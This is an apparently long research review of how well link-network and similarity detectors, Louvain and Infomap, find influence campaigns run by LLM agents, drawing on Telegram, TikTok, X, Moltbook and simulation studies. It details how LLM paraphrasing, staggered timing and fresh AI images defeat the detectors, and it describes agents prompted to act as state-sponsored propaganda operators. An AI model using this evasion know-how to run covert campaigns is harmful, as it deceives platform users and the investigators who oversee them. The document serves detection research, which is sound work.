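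Little is public about how anyone detected these campaigns. US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the activity to the groups, but the Jerusalem Post's summary doesn't describe their methods, so there is no basis for saying that link networks or any other kind of community detection found the accounts. If different accounts posted the content for and against Netanyahu, grouping accounts by opinion would have split IntelEye's network, as it would have split PromptPasta.

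A month earlier, Meta had reported in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it had not yet seen agents used extensively at scale. The two findings may be compatible, because Meta was mainly describing its investigations in the first half of the year. Meta says its detection relies on behaviour and technical indicators, so it should work however convincing AI-generated content becomes. A platform has technical data, such as login records, that outside researchers can't see.

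### How few accounts a link table can hold

Even in a very large dataset, few accounts may share enough links to compare. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, analysed 4.6 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from October 7 to December 15, 2023. It isn't a known case of LLM-run accounts, but the researchers applied the same filters to five kinds of evidence, which makes them easy to compare. They kept items that at least five accounts had used, and then accounts that had used at least five of those items:

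| Evidence | Accounts left | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts they retweeted | 159,120 | 43,807 |
| Words | 49,339 | 19,025 |
| Images | 36,455 | 72,856 |
| Hashtags | 6,643 | 16,389 |
| Links | 227 | 500 |

Only about one account in 6,700 stayed in the link table. Retweets made up 88% of the data, and the researchers did not count the links in them. The remaining posts averaged about 0.37 per account, so few accounts could reach five different links.

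The researchers then measured similarity with TF-IDF and kept only the strongest 0.001% of ties. None of these was based on links. The cut-off was so strict that this result doesn't rule out coordinated link sharing. The 227 accounts form only 25,651 pairs, and 0.001% of those is about a quarter of one tie. If the researchers applied the cut-off to the link network separately, it would have removed every tie, whatever the accounts had posted. If they ranked all five kinds of ties together, the link ties were ranked against a much larger number of ties from retweets and words.

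After merging the five networks, Elmas and colleagues found 11 groups of at least six accounts, with 541 accounts in total. They didn't need Louvain or Infomap because the groups were connected components. Eight groups came from retweets and three from repeated text. Text worked better than links here because the accounts in those three groups had copied and pasted the same messages. An LLM could have reworded each message and removed much of the word overlap that connected the accounts.

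The accounts in one of the three groups had posted the same sentence about civilians suffering in war, with a link to a page urging the US Congress to call for a ceasefire. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organization, had openly launched the campaign. The accounts had posted almost nothing else but retweets, so they fell short of the filter's minimum of five links. If an LLM had reworded the sentence for each account, the shared link might have been the best remaining evidence, and the filter would have discarded it.

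A filter based on rarity could avoid this by keeping an account that posted only one link, if few others have posted it. But it would also let in many small groups of friends, fans and colleagues, so the investigator would have more innocent groups to check.

### Looking beyond links on TikTok

TikTok accounts publish mostly video and sound. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.35 million videos about the US election that 362,000 users posted from August to October 2024. Links in comments were too sparse to be useful, and most led to other TikTok videos.

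Links in the video descriptions were more informative. After keeping only the most central accounts in the co-domain network, the researchers found 16 in August with the same presidential candidate's name in their usernames. Their links used slightly different domains but all led to one page promoting a film associated with the candidate. The researchers found 33 such accounts in September and none in October.

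A search based on links alone would have missed most of the campaign. In August, the researchers also found 102 accounts with the same candidate's name that had posted videos with identical speech, and 67 that had posted near-identical videos. These groups overlapped little with one another or with the accounts that shared links. If all 102 belonged to the same campaign, as the researchers think likely, the link method found at most 16% of it that month.

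To compare speech, Luceri and colleagues transcribed the audio and calculated embeddings of the transcripts. They connected two accounts only if, at least twice, both posted videos in the same second with perfectly matching speech. Coincidental matches are therefore very unlikely, but accounts could evade the test by posting a few seconds apart or rewording the script.

The researchers used other evidence to find campaigns that had not appeared in the link network. In August, 68 accounts supporting another candidate used identical hashtags in the same order, and more than a third of their videos had AI-generated voices. In September, a different set of 68 accounts posted split-screen videos that paired political footage with unrelated clips, such as chocolate-making. The researchers think this was meant to hide that the accounts were reusing the same material.

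Some features that looked promising didn't help. Users who replied by video to the same people seemed to be genuine partisans arguing with opponents. Comments with similar wording mostly came from people who had watched the same trending videos. An investigator looking for a campaign like the one Linvill and Warren studied could have the same problem, because everyone who replies to a popular post is responding to the same subject.

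### What investigators can use instead

The evidence that remains differs from case to case:

| Case | Evidence from links | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 686 accounts that only replied | None reported | Reply targets, metadata, leaked prompts |
| Green Cicada in 2026 | None reported | Coordinated messages, structure of the text |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Shared with ordinary readers | ChatGPT records, images, hashtags |
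| September 2026 agents | None reported | Unpublished intelligence |
| Israel-Hamas war | No ties survived | Retweets, copied text |
| TikTok | One promoted web page | Timing, speech, video, hashtag order |

Accounts from separate campaigns, like organic users, can reply to the same posts. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) describes two operations that commented on the same Facebook posts in the Philippines. A Chinese operation attacked the national government, while one aligned with the Philippine state attacked the country's communist insurgency. Clustering accounts only by the posts they commented on could put both operations in one community.

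Posting times help identify influence accounts when an operator posts on a schedule. The TikTok accounts with near-identical videos were active almost exclusively between 6 and 8 p.m. UTC, while organic users' activity was spread across the day. But Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, a study of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, concludes that influence accounts are behaving more like people.

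Shared images can connect accounts only if the operator reuses them and the software recognizes the copies. When Elmas and colleagues tested their image matching, 98% of the pairs it matched were real duplicates or near-duplicates, but it found only 48% of such pairs. Operators can also use AI to make new images instead of reusing old ones. Meta removed 35 accounts linked to Iran that posed as Americans and used AI to make some of their memes, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). If an operator makes a new image for each account, image matching won't connect the accounts.

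Account creation dates can expose a batch of new accounts, but operators can buy accounts instead of opening them, as IntelEye says it did. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they had aged. Two unrelated customers of such a supplier could receive accounts created on the same dates, so matching dates alone wouldn't show that one operator controlled them.

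An AI company's logs can show that a model wrote the posts, which a link network cannot. They can also reveal planning. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. But these logs cover only what users do on the company's service, so an operator who runs an open model on private computers leaves no such record with the developer. The September 2026 campaigns used open Chinese models, and OpenAI says China's "cyber special operations" also emphasize running such models locally.

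## Simulated campaigns run by LLM agents

In a simulation, researchers write the agents' instructions and know every account, so they can test whether LLM-run accounts form distinct communities when no person scripts their coordination. Investigators of real campaigns rarely see the operator's instructions or a full list of its accounts, and they saw neither for the agent-run campaigns reported in September 2026.

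### Ten campaign agents among forty ordinary users

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) simulated a platform modelled on X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played organic users, with profiles based on real Twitter users. Half of the organic users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed the campaign. In each of 50 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others. It could then post, comment, re-share, like, follow or do nothing.

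The researchers compared three settings and ran each one ten times:

- **Common Goal:** the campaign agents know the candidate and the hashtag, but not who their teammates are.
- **Teammate Awareness:** they also get a list of their teammates' names.
- **Collective Decision-Making:** they also hold a private discussion every five rounds. Each agent proposes three strategies, and a separate coordinating agent sends back the five most popular.

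The table gives the averages. Density, clustering and reciprocity all describe comments and re-shares within each group. Clustering measures how often an agent's partners are tied to each other, and reciprocity is the share of ties that are returned.

| | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making | Organic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
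| Clustering | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Similarity of posts' meaning | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Similarity of re-shares | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Campaign agents were more tightly connected than organic ones even when they didn't know who their teammates were. Without that knowledge, 83% of their re-shares were of teammates' posts, although teammates made up only nine of the 49 other agents (18%). When they had a list of their teammates' names, the figure rose to 96%.

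The reciprocity row adds little evidence of coordination beyond the density row, because the campaign agents' reciprocity mostly reflects how many ties they had. The two rows are compatible only if density counts a pair as tied when either agent has interacted with the other. If so, random ties would be reciprocated about 50% of the time in the Common Goal setting and 68% with Teammate Awareness. The simulation's figures were only slightly higher, at 56% and 70%.

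Some differences between settings are also small. The rise in text similarity from 0.86 to 0.87 is statistically significant in the researchers' test but too small to help an investigator. The test also compares pairs of posts, and the pairs aren't independent because the same ten agents wrote all the posts.

In a larger simulation, 100 of 500 agents belonged to the campaign, and every agent had a 4% chance of acting in each of 300 rounds. Density fell to between 0.028 and 0.048, or about three to five partners per campaign agent. Similarity of re-shares held up much better, at 0.28 to 0.40. The study gives no figures for organic agents in this simulation, so it's unclear how much the campaign stood out from them.

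### How much the prompts scripted

The university's announcement, Ballon's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), highlights that simply telling agents who their teammates were produced coordination nearly as strong as strategy meetings did. The study likewise says agents received no explicit coordination guidelines. However, the prompt in its appendix ordered agents to "actively coordinate" with their teammates and added that "coordination is not optional".

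In the Teammate Awareness setting, agents know who their teammates are and are told to coordinate, but they have no detailed plan. The results show that agents can follow that instruction, but this doesn't mean they would coordinate spontaneously just because they know their teammates. A fairer test of spontaneous coordination would identify the teammates without telling the agents to coordinate.

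The Common Goal setting comes closer to unscripted behaviour, though its prompt still described each agent as a state-sponsored operator in an orchestrated campaign. The secret hashtag could also explain the clustering. At the start, only campaign agents used it, so an agent searching for it would find its teammates without knowing who they were.

In this setting, the similarity of re-shares was already 0.16 higher than among organic agents, and the names and meetings together added only another 0.08. An operator may therefore get much of the clustering just by giving every agent the same task.

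These results come from one model. In additional experiments, smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B often struggled to write suitable campaign posts.

### Would Louvain have separated the campaign?

Orlando and colleagues don't report running Louvain or Infomap, but we can roughly estimate from their figures whether Louvain would separate the campaign from the organic agents. In the Common Goal setting, organic agents directed about 25% of their re-shares to campaign posts. If each of the 50 agents re-shares once, with that re-share divided in the average proportions, the total tie weight is 50, of which 11.7 runs between the two groups. The groups have combined strengths of 28.3 and 71.7, so merging them would raise modularity only if the weight between them exceeded 28.3 × 71.7 / 100, or about 20.3. Because 11.7 is below that threshold, Louvain would keep them apart.

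The result can change if sympathizers form their own group. Suppose the 20 agents who share the campaign's politics make all the organic re-shares of its posts, otherwise re-share only one another, and receive all of the campaign's few outside re-shares. The threshold for merging the two groups is then about 9.0, and the ties between them total 11.7, so Louvain would return one community of ten campaign agents and 20 sympathizers, with perfect recall but only 33% precision. A more persuasive campaign would be even harder to separate, because more of its ties would lead to real supporters.

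The study measures comments, re-shares, follows and hashtags, and doesn't report whether the agents shared any web links. It doesn't directly test a co-URL network, so its findings about interaction networks apply to link networks only by analogy.

The closest analogy to link sharing is the similarity of the agents' re-shares, which the researchers calculated with TF-IDF and cosine similarity, the same method investigators use for links. If the agents had had a campaign website to promote, they might have converged on its address as they did on one another's posts.

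### Four busy accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides data from a real platform, but its agents were not necessarily acting on their own. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, and a security flaw let people post as any agent.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) analyzes the platform's first two weeks. Four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32.4%) in the first observation period. Li compared the accounts' timing and text to test whether one operator controlled them.

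The timing suggests common control. On the 877 posts where at least two of the accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li also reports that the accounts commented, on average, about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If two accounts reacted independently, with random delays averaging 12 minutes, the median gap would be about eight minutes. Nearly all their dated comments (99.8%) were from a single day, February 5.

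Two unrelated programs could also produce short gaps if they checked the same list of new posts at the same times. The four accounts together averaged more than one comment per second on February 5, so some close matches would occur by chance. Li mentions a comparison with random arrival times but gives no results from it.

An investigator who grouped accounts by text, however, would have had little reason to put these four together. Comments by the same busy account had an average cosine similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for a baseline of other accounts. Comments by different busy accounts were about as dissimilar, at 0.160. Li suggests that either several operators ran the accounts or one operator deliberately varied the prompts.

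Li also used the regularity of posting times to separate autonomous agents from those prompted by people, and classified 15.3% of the accounts with enough posts as autonomous. Li mainly checked this method by looking at which accounts returned first after a 44-hour outage, but the paper contradicts itself about which ones did. Li warns that errors may remain because the work took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

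On Moltbook, 1.09% of ties were reciprocal, compared with 39–41% among the simulated organic agents. Much of this gap comes from network size. In a network as sparse as Moltbook's, about 0.013% of ties would be reciprocal by chance. In a simulation of 50 agents, nearly every agent has a chance to meet every other, so dense, reciprocal groups form much more easily.

A second dataset, *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026), connects agents that acted on the same post or comment at nearly the same time, much like a co-URL network with a time window. The dataset covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, and 98.33% of the coordination episodes it identifies lasted less than a day. The method counts only activity soon after a post appears, which partly explains why the episodes were short.

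Posts with coordinated engagement also received about 500% more early interactions than matched posts. That comparison is partly circular, because the method selects posts that several agents reacted to early. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that their labels are not confirmed cases of coordination. Many Moltbook agents checked the site on a schedule, so some may have reacted to the same new post at about the same time without a shared aim.

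### A campaign recorded from planning to evaluation

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulate more of a campaign's life cycle than the USC study does. Each main experiment has 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 influence accounts, and one additional run has ten times as many of both. The agents run on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. A campaign goes through ten phases:

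1. **Reconnaissance:** study the population.
2. **Narrative design:** prepare messages.
3. **Infrastructure:** establish accounts without posting campaign material.
4. **Content production:** publish the first campaign posts.
5. **Laundering:** relay or cross-reference earlier campaign material.
6. **Integration:** join civilians' conversations.
7. **Amplification:** keep circulating the material.
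8. **Absorption:** step back while civilians encounter it.
9. **Adaptation:** assess progress and revise the guidance.
10. **Evaluation:** summarize the results.

The system records each public action, which civilians saw the content, and how an LLM judged its relevance and persuasiveness. It then applies a fixed rule to update the civilians' simulated opinions. Researchers could use these records to rebuild a network for each phase and see when a campaign becomes detectable. They could not detect the campaign from shared campaign links in the first three phases, because the accounts publish no campaign material until the fourth.

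In IO Factory, a manager agent sends private guidance to the influence accounts, and the current phase limits what they can do, so the study doesn't show that coordination emerges without a script. The average coordinated posting score was a perfect 1.000 in both main experiments, with no variation between runs. The study gives no comparable score for civilians, so it doesn't show how well the measure would distinguish the campaign from ordinary users.

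For each campaign run, Olejnik and colleagues also ran a baseline with the same civilians but no influence accounts or manager. Comparing the two runs shows how much the campaign changed civilians' simulated opinions, but not why the influence accounts resembled one another, because the baseline doesn't contain them.

### Coordination or the same reaction to the same input?

Agents may cluster because they respond to one another in pursuit of a goal, or because copies of the same model react similarly to the same feed, even if no agent responds to the others.

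Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, show how strong this second effect can be. They had agents in groups of four each decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The group did best if about a third of its members took part. Each prompt could also include an irrelevant identification number.

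When all four agents saw the same number, they made the same choice in 91% of groups running on GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those on Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the agents had chosen independently, they would have agreed in 19% and 22% of groups. The agents tended to take part when the number fell in the lowest third of its range, so seeing the same number led them to the same decision. Telling them to choose independently reduced unanimity only to 61% and 69%.

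Given identical prompts without an identification number, groups of GPT-6 Sol agents were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. To agree more often, they needed a shared detail on which to base their choice. A trending headline might provide one on a social platform, but Ezaki and colleagues tested yes-or-no choices, not decisions about which links to share.

Other experiments give similar warnings:

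- *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that two copies of the same model tend to settle on the same option in games that reward matching, although this ability doesn't carry over cleanly to teams.
- *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) argues that agents who reason alike about the same past events can move together by accident.
- In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents who didn't know that others existed still used results the others had stored. When a list showed such an entry, an agent went on to read another agent's result in 213 of 215 runs of one version of the experiment and 280 of 286 of the other.

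The shared-memory study recommends separating access, influence and intent. An agent can see another's material without using it, or use it without trying to cooperate. In a link network, accounts that draw on the same stored list of articles could therefore share the same links without planning together.

Social influence can produce clusters too. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, report that LLM agents connect with similar agents and influence one another, much as people do. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, find that interaction among agents can strengthen, create or reverse a model's biases, depending on group size.

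The organic agents in the USC simulation ran on the same model as the campaign agents, so they serve as a partial control. Their posts had a similarity of only 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.86 for the campaign's posts, so the shared model can't by itself explain the campaign's higher figure. The control is only partial because the organic agents had different profiles and opposing politics, while the campaign agents all had the same candidate, hashtag and instructions.

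A better experiment would keep the model, profiles and recommended organic posts the same and vary only whether agents have a campaign goal and whether they can see one another. Agents that can't see one another would each run in a separate copy of the platform.

| | Agents see one another | Each agent is alone in its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Campaign goal** | Similarity from the model, the instructions and interaction | Similarity from the model and the instructions |
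| **No campaign goal** | Similarity from the model and interaction | Similarity from the model |

Researchers would then measure how often agents in each group re-shared the same organic posts or links. If campaign agents in separate copies of the platform overlapped as much as those on a single platform, the agents' responses to one another would not explain the clustering. If overlap rose only when agents had a goal and could see one another, coordination would be the better explanation.

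Neither the USC study nor IO Factory included isolated agents. Ezaki and colleagues came closest by comparing shared inputs with private ones, but they did not do so on a social platform. Giving each agent a different model would not be a reliable substitute for isolating them. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models they tested made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time when given the same number, compared with 53% expected by chance.

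Researchers could also analyse activity logs statistically. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* proposes a test that distinguishes agents that are merely synchronised from those whose combined behaviour improves the group's performance. It applies the test to a guessing game, where performance is easier to define than in an influence campaign.

The cause of the clustering may not matter much to an investigator looking at one operator's accounts, since they belong together either way, but it matters a great deal for false positives. If thousands of unrelated people let the same model choose articles for them from the same news feed, a co-URL network could connect them as closely as accounts in a campaign. The same problem can affect text, including in the simulated Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis use to test how much coordination can be recovered from similarity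 of meaning.

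## A controlled test on Telegram with planted LLM campaigns

*TeleTwin* is the closest thing to a test of link detection against LLM-run accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted LLM-written campaigns among real Telegram channels and checked whether five detectors could find them. Because they created the campaigns, they knew every member. But they ranked individual channels instead of dividing them into communities, so only some of their results apply to Louvain and Infomap.

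### How the researchers planted the campaigns

A Telegram channel is a one-way feed from its owner to subscribers, and channels can forward one another's posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels published between March and August 2025, a period that includes the June war between Iran and Israel. About a fifth of the messages were about Gaza or Iran.

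The researchers found most of the channels by starting from six they already knew and following forwarded messages to others. This favoured pro-Russian channels, because the mainstream outlets among those six forwarded nothing. A separate search added 28 channels to improve the balance. The collection covers only English and Russian, so it leaves out the large Israeli news channels, which publish in Hebrew.

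Each planted campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model released in 2024, wrote their posts, imitating the voices of real channels. Each channel published ten filler posts a day about the news, plus either one or four posts pushing an invented story, such as a claim that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. The researchers added these posts to their own copy of the data, not to Telegram.

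They tested 20 campaigns that differed in several ways:

- **Wording:** all channels posted the same text, each posted its own paraphrase, half wrote in English and half in Russian, or each restated the claim in its borrowed voice (the "persona" campaigns).
- **Timing:** the channels posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours.
- **Links:** the posts linked to the campaign's own made-up website or had no link.
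- **Story:** the claims named invented organizations or were vague rumours without distinctive names.
- **Period:** the campaign ran during two calm weeks in July or the first two weeks of the war.

The 20 campaigns don't cover every combination, and only two used links. The researchers generated each campaign three times, with new text and different borrowed voices, and averaged the results.

### Five detectors and one scoring rule

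Each detector looks for a different kind of match between two channels:

- **Identical text:** they post the same text within an hour.
- **Co-URL:** they post the same web address within an hour.
- **Synchrony:** they post in the same two-minute intervals more often than their activity would predict.
- **Lexical similarity:** they publish posts with similar words and word pairs within six hours.
- **Semantic similarity:** they publish posts with similar embeddings within six hours, in either language.

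To turn matches into a tie between channels i and j, the researchers calculate

w_ij = c_ij / √(n_i n_j),

where c_ij is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n_i and n_j are the numbers of original posts by each channel. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Without the division, large news channels outranked the planted ones in early tests, because outlets that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts.

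Suppose a planted channel publishes 14 posts a day, and four of them each match one post by every partner. If all the channels are equally active, each tie is 4/14, or 0.29, and the channel's score is 1.43. If the channel instead publishes one campaign post and ten filler posts a day, each tie is 1/11 and the score is 0.45.

### Results among real channels

The table gives ROC-AUC scores for seven of the 20 campaigns, all with ten channels and all in the calm period:

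| Campaign | Identical text | Co-URL | Synchrony | Lexical | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases with a link, over six hours | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
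| Paraphrased rumours, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Persona rumours, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Co-URL detection was perfect for both campaigns that carried a link and no better than guessing for the other 18. It succeeded even when channels spread their posts over six hours, although it counts only links shared within an hour of each other. If each channel picks a random time in those six hours, two channels post within an hour of each other about 31% of the time. At four campaign posts a day, each pair would match about 17 times in two weeks.

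For campaigns without a link, the AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.51, probably because hardly any channels posted the same address within an hour. If every planted channel scored zero, an AUC of 0.49 would mean that only about 2% of the real channels had any link tie. Few real channels could therefore have outranked the planted channels in the two campaigns with links.

Identical-text detection was perfect when the planted channels copied one another and fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when they did not. The lowest scores are below 0.5 because some real channels repeat one another's text, so they rank above planted channels that repeat nothing. Synchrony detection worked only when the planted channels posted within five minutes of each other.

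Lexical similarity worked better on paraphrases, especially in large campaigns. For paraphrases posted over six hours, its AUC was 0.63 with five channels, 0.88 with ten and 0.95 with 20. The five-channel result is low partly because the scoring rule adds up five ties for each channel, but each campaign member has only four partners. The detector also did surprisingly well on persona rumours, perhaps helped by the 3–6% of campaign posts that were exact copies because the model had failed to rewrite them.

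### Semantic similarity fails on quiet campaigns

Semantic similarity had an AUC of 1.00 for all 18 campaigns that had four posts per channel per day. Mixing languages made no difference. At one post a day, the AUC dropped to 0.94 for paraphrased rumours and 0.87 for persona rumours.

The ranking would be nearly useless to an investigator, even though these figures still look good. Among the ten highest-scoring channels, precision was 0.10 for the paraphrased rumours and 0.03 for the persona rumours, which means the three top-ten lists for the persona rumours contained one planted channel in total. Average precision was 0.32 and 0.18, respectively.

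The scoring rule explains much of the drop. The researchers calculated the semantic scores of 100 real channels during one week in July. The median was 0.14, and a tenth scored above 0.44. By the earlier estimate, a planted channel with four campaign posts a day scores about 1.43, far above nearly all the real channels. One with a single campaign post scores about 0.45, so roughly ten real channels would outrank it and fill the top ten.

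One model wrote all of the planted channels' filler in response to the same headlines, which could have made the channels easier to detect. Antonakaki and Ioannidis don't report a test with channels that published only filler, but the effect was probably limited, since the detector mostly missed the quiet campaigns, which had just as much filler.

A newer model might also vary its paraphrases more than Qwen2.5 did. The perfect semantic scores are therefore weaker evidence about current LLM-run campaigns than the failures of identical-text detection, because any competent paraphrase would cause those failures.

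### False positives by political perspective

To compare errors across political perspectives, the researchers set each detector's cut-off low enough to catch 80% of the planted channels. The semantic detector then wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels for campaigns with four posts a day, but 16.6% for the quiet persona campaign. With 195 real channels, that would be about 32 false alarms for eight planted channels.

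The errors were uneven:

| Perspective of the real channels | Share flagged by the semantic detector |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran and its allies | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Lexical similarity produced a different pattern. During the war, it flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels, 56% of the aggregators and 8% of Palestinian or Arab channels. The first figure is very rough because there were only eight Israeli channels. Still, one detector can produce many false alarms in a community that another detector, in another period, does not flag.

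Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the errors to channels that repeat the same sources, such as aggregators relaying the same news agencies and state-aligned outlets echoing one another. Some of these may not be errors, because the researchers knew which channels they had planted but not whether any of the real ones were coordinating. A state-aligned network that was coordinating would count as false positives.

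The number of real channels is also small. Among 100,000 channels, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 300 false alarms.

### The same detectors inside a simulation

The second half of the experiment placed campaigns in a simulated version of the Telegram channels. Qwen2.5 ran 100 channels, using each one's description, past posts and habits from March to May. The simulation also replayed real messages from another 20 state-affiliated channels to bring in news. Every simulated hour, the model read recent posts in each channel's feed and selected what to publish or forward.

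The simulation followed the news fairly well. Its daily number of posts about Gaza and Iran correlated at 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model that posted more when the state-affiliated channels did. Nobody told the simulation's model that a war had begun, but its number of these posts more than doubled on the first day of the war, while the real number rose more than tenfold.

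Detection failed almost completely. The researchers tested three kinds of campaign, each in two runs of one simulated week. The semantic detector's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61, although it had found the same kinds of campaign perfectly among real channels. To catch 80% of the planted channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis identify two causes. One is that the planted channels published an average of 45.5 filler posts a day in the simulation instead of ten. By the earlier estimate, this alone would cut a planted channel's score from 1.43 to about 0.40. Even among real channels, a campaign with this much filler might be as hard to find as the quiet ones.

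The second cause had a larger effect. With no campaign present, the simulated channels had a median semantic score of 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of their real counterparts. For channels with equal numbers of posts, a score of 6.1 means each post matches about 1.2 posts by each of the five closest channels. At 0.14, only about one post in 36 has such a match. The simulated channels all used the same model to react to the same news, so they all resembled a campaign to the detector.

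*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that conclusions from such simulations may not apply to real populations when the agents are too alike. In this test the agents are so alike that the low scores don't measure how well semantic detection works on Telegram today. The scores do support the researchers' warning that campaigns may become harder to distinguish as more ordinary users write with LLMs.

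None of the three simulated campaigns appears to have used links, so the experiment didn't test whether shared links would still expose a campaign of LLM-written posts. They might, because posts can be similar in meaning without linking to the same page.

### Organic channels that repeated the campaign's story

In two of the three simulated campaigns, the researchers let organic channels see campaign posts in their feeds. These channels rarely forwarded the posts, but some retold the story in their own words. With paraphrased posts, 15 organic channels published 46 retellings in one run and 31 in the other. With persona posts, 10 channels published 50 retellings in one run and 12 channels published 24 in the other. When organic channels couldn't see the campaign, none repeated its story.

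In each run with paraphrases, the semantic detector flagged 64 to 66 organic channels as campaign members, including 11 of the 15 persuaded channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that persuaded channels are among the most likely to cause false positives, but the figures only weakly support this. The detector flagged more than half of all organic channels, so about eight of the 15 would be expected by chance, or nearly ten if it flagged none of the 20 channels that replayed real messages.

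The concern is still reasonable, because someone who believes a campaign's story and repeats it will resemble the campaign. The same would happen in a co-URL network if that person also shared the campaign's links.

### From ranked channels to communities

As with PromptPasta, Louvain and Infomap have no basis for grouping a campaign's channels if their posts have no links in common. If a channel has no ties, moving it to another community does not change modularity, and Infomap's random walker never visits it. An algorithm may still list the channel in its output, but only as a group of one or in an arbitrary community.

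Louvain and Infomap should both find a campaign that shares a link nobody else uses. If the planted channels have no other links in common with other channels, they form a separate component. TeleTwin tested this easiest case, because the linked website didn't exist outside the experiment. The accounts in OpenAI's data center case linked to mainstream news, but none of the planted campaigns did.

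An example shows what could happen with a popular link. Suppose ten planted channels each publish 14 posts a day, and four of these link to news stories. Another 20 organic channels publish 50 posts a day each and link to the same four stories within the hour. Under TeleTwin's formula, the ties are:

- 0.29 between two planted channels;
- 0.15 between a planted and an organic channel;
- 0.08 between two organic channels.

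Each planted channel has a score of 1.43 and each organic one 0.76, so the ranking separates them perfectly. But in a network of only these 30 channels, Louvain and Infomap would both put all of them in one community. Louvain would merge the two groups because the ties between them total 30.2, and merging raises modularity when that total is above 29.1. Infomap would merge them because its description of a random walk takes 4.84 bits per step with one community and 5.77 with two. The merged community would contain the whole campaign, but two thirds of its members would be organic.

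The planted channels rank first only because the stories make up a larger share of their output. If they also published 50 posts a day, all the ties would be equal and the ranking would fail too. Unlike TF-IDF, TeleTwin's formula doesn't adjust for how many other channels share a link, only for how much a channel posts.

Real campaigns also tend to be less clear-cut than planted ones. When Silva and colleagues combined reposts, hashtags and links to rank accounts in nine labelled Twitter campaigns, their best method had an average AUC of about 0.75. Scores for individual campaigns ranged from 0.34 for an Iranian campaign to 1.00 for a Venezuelan one.

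### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have run both Louvain and Infomap on a link network that contains known LLM-run accounts, though several come close.

*Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* applies Louvain and Infomap to a link network with known campaign members, but its Russian accounts date from 2009 to 2018. Mannocci and colleagues found that the largest link community with only campaign accounts had 208 members under Louvain and 214 under Infomap, each about 6% of the campaign's 3,293 accounts. So even without LLMs, a community made up entirely of campaign accounts may contain only a small part of the operation.

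The type of activity used to connect accounts affects clustering for AI agents, as it does for people. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) ran Louvain on AI agents from Moltbook, using shared forums and comments instead of links. Ties between communities made up 35.2% of all ties when agents were connected by taking part in the same forums, and 69.6% when they were connected by commenting on one another's posts.

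*Form Without Function* (2026) extracted 971,325 links from agents' posts and comments on Moltbook. Because 48.4% led to clawhub.ai and another 10.0% to Moltbook itself, an investigator would have to remove both sites or compare full URLs instead of domains. But Moltbook has no list of campaign members to check the communities against, and people could post as agents.

Simulations do have such lists, but neither the USC study nor Olejnik and colleagues report running Louvain or Infomap on a link network. Both also used a single model for all their organic users, so those users' posts may be unrealistically alike, as in TeleTwin.

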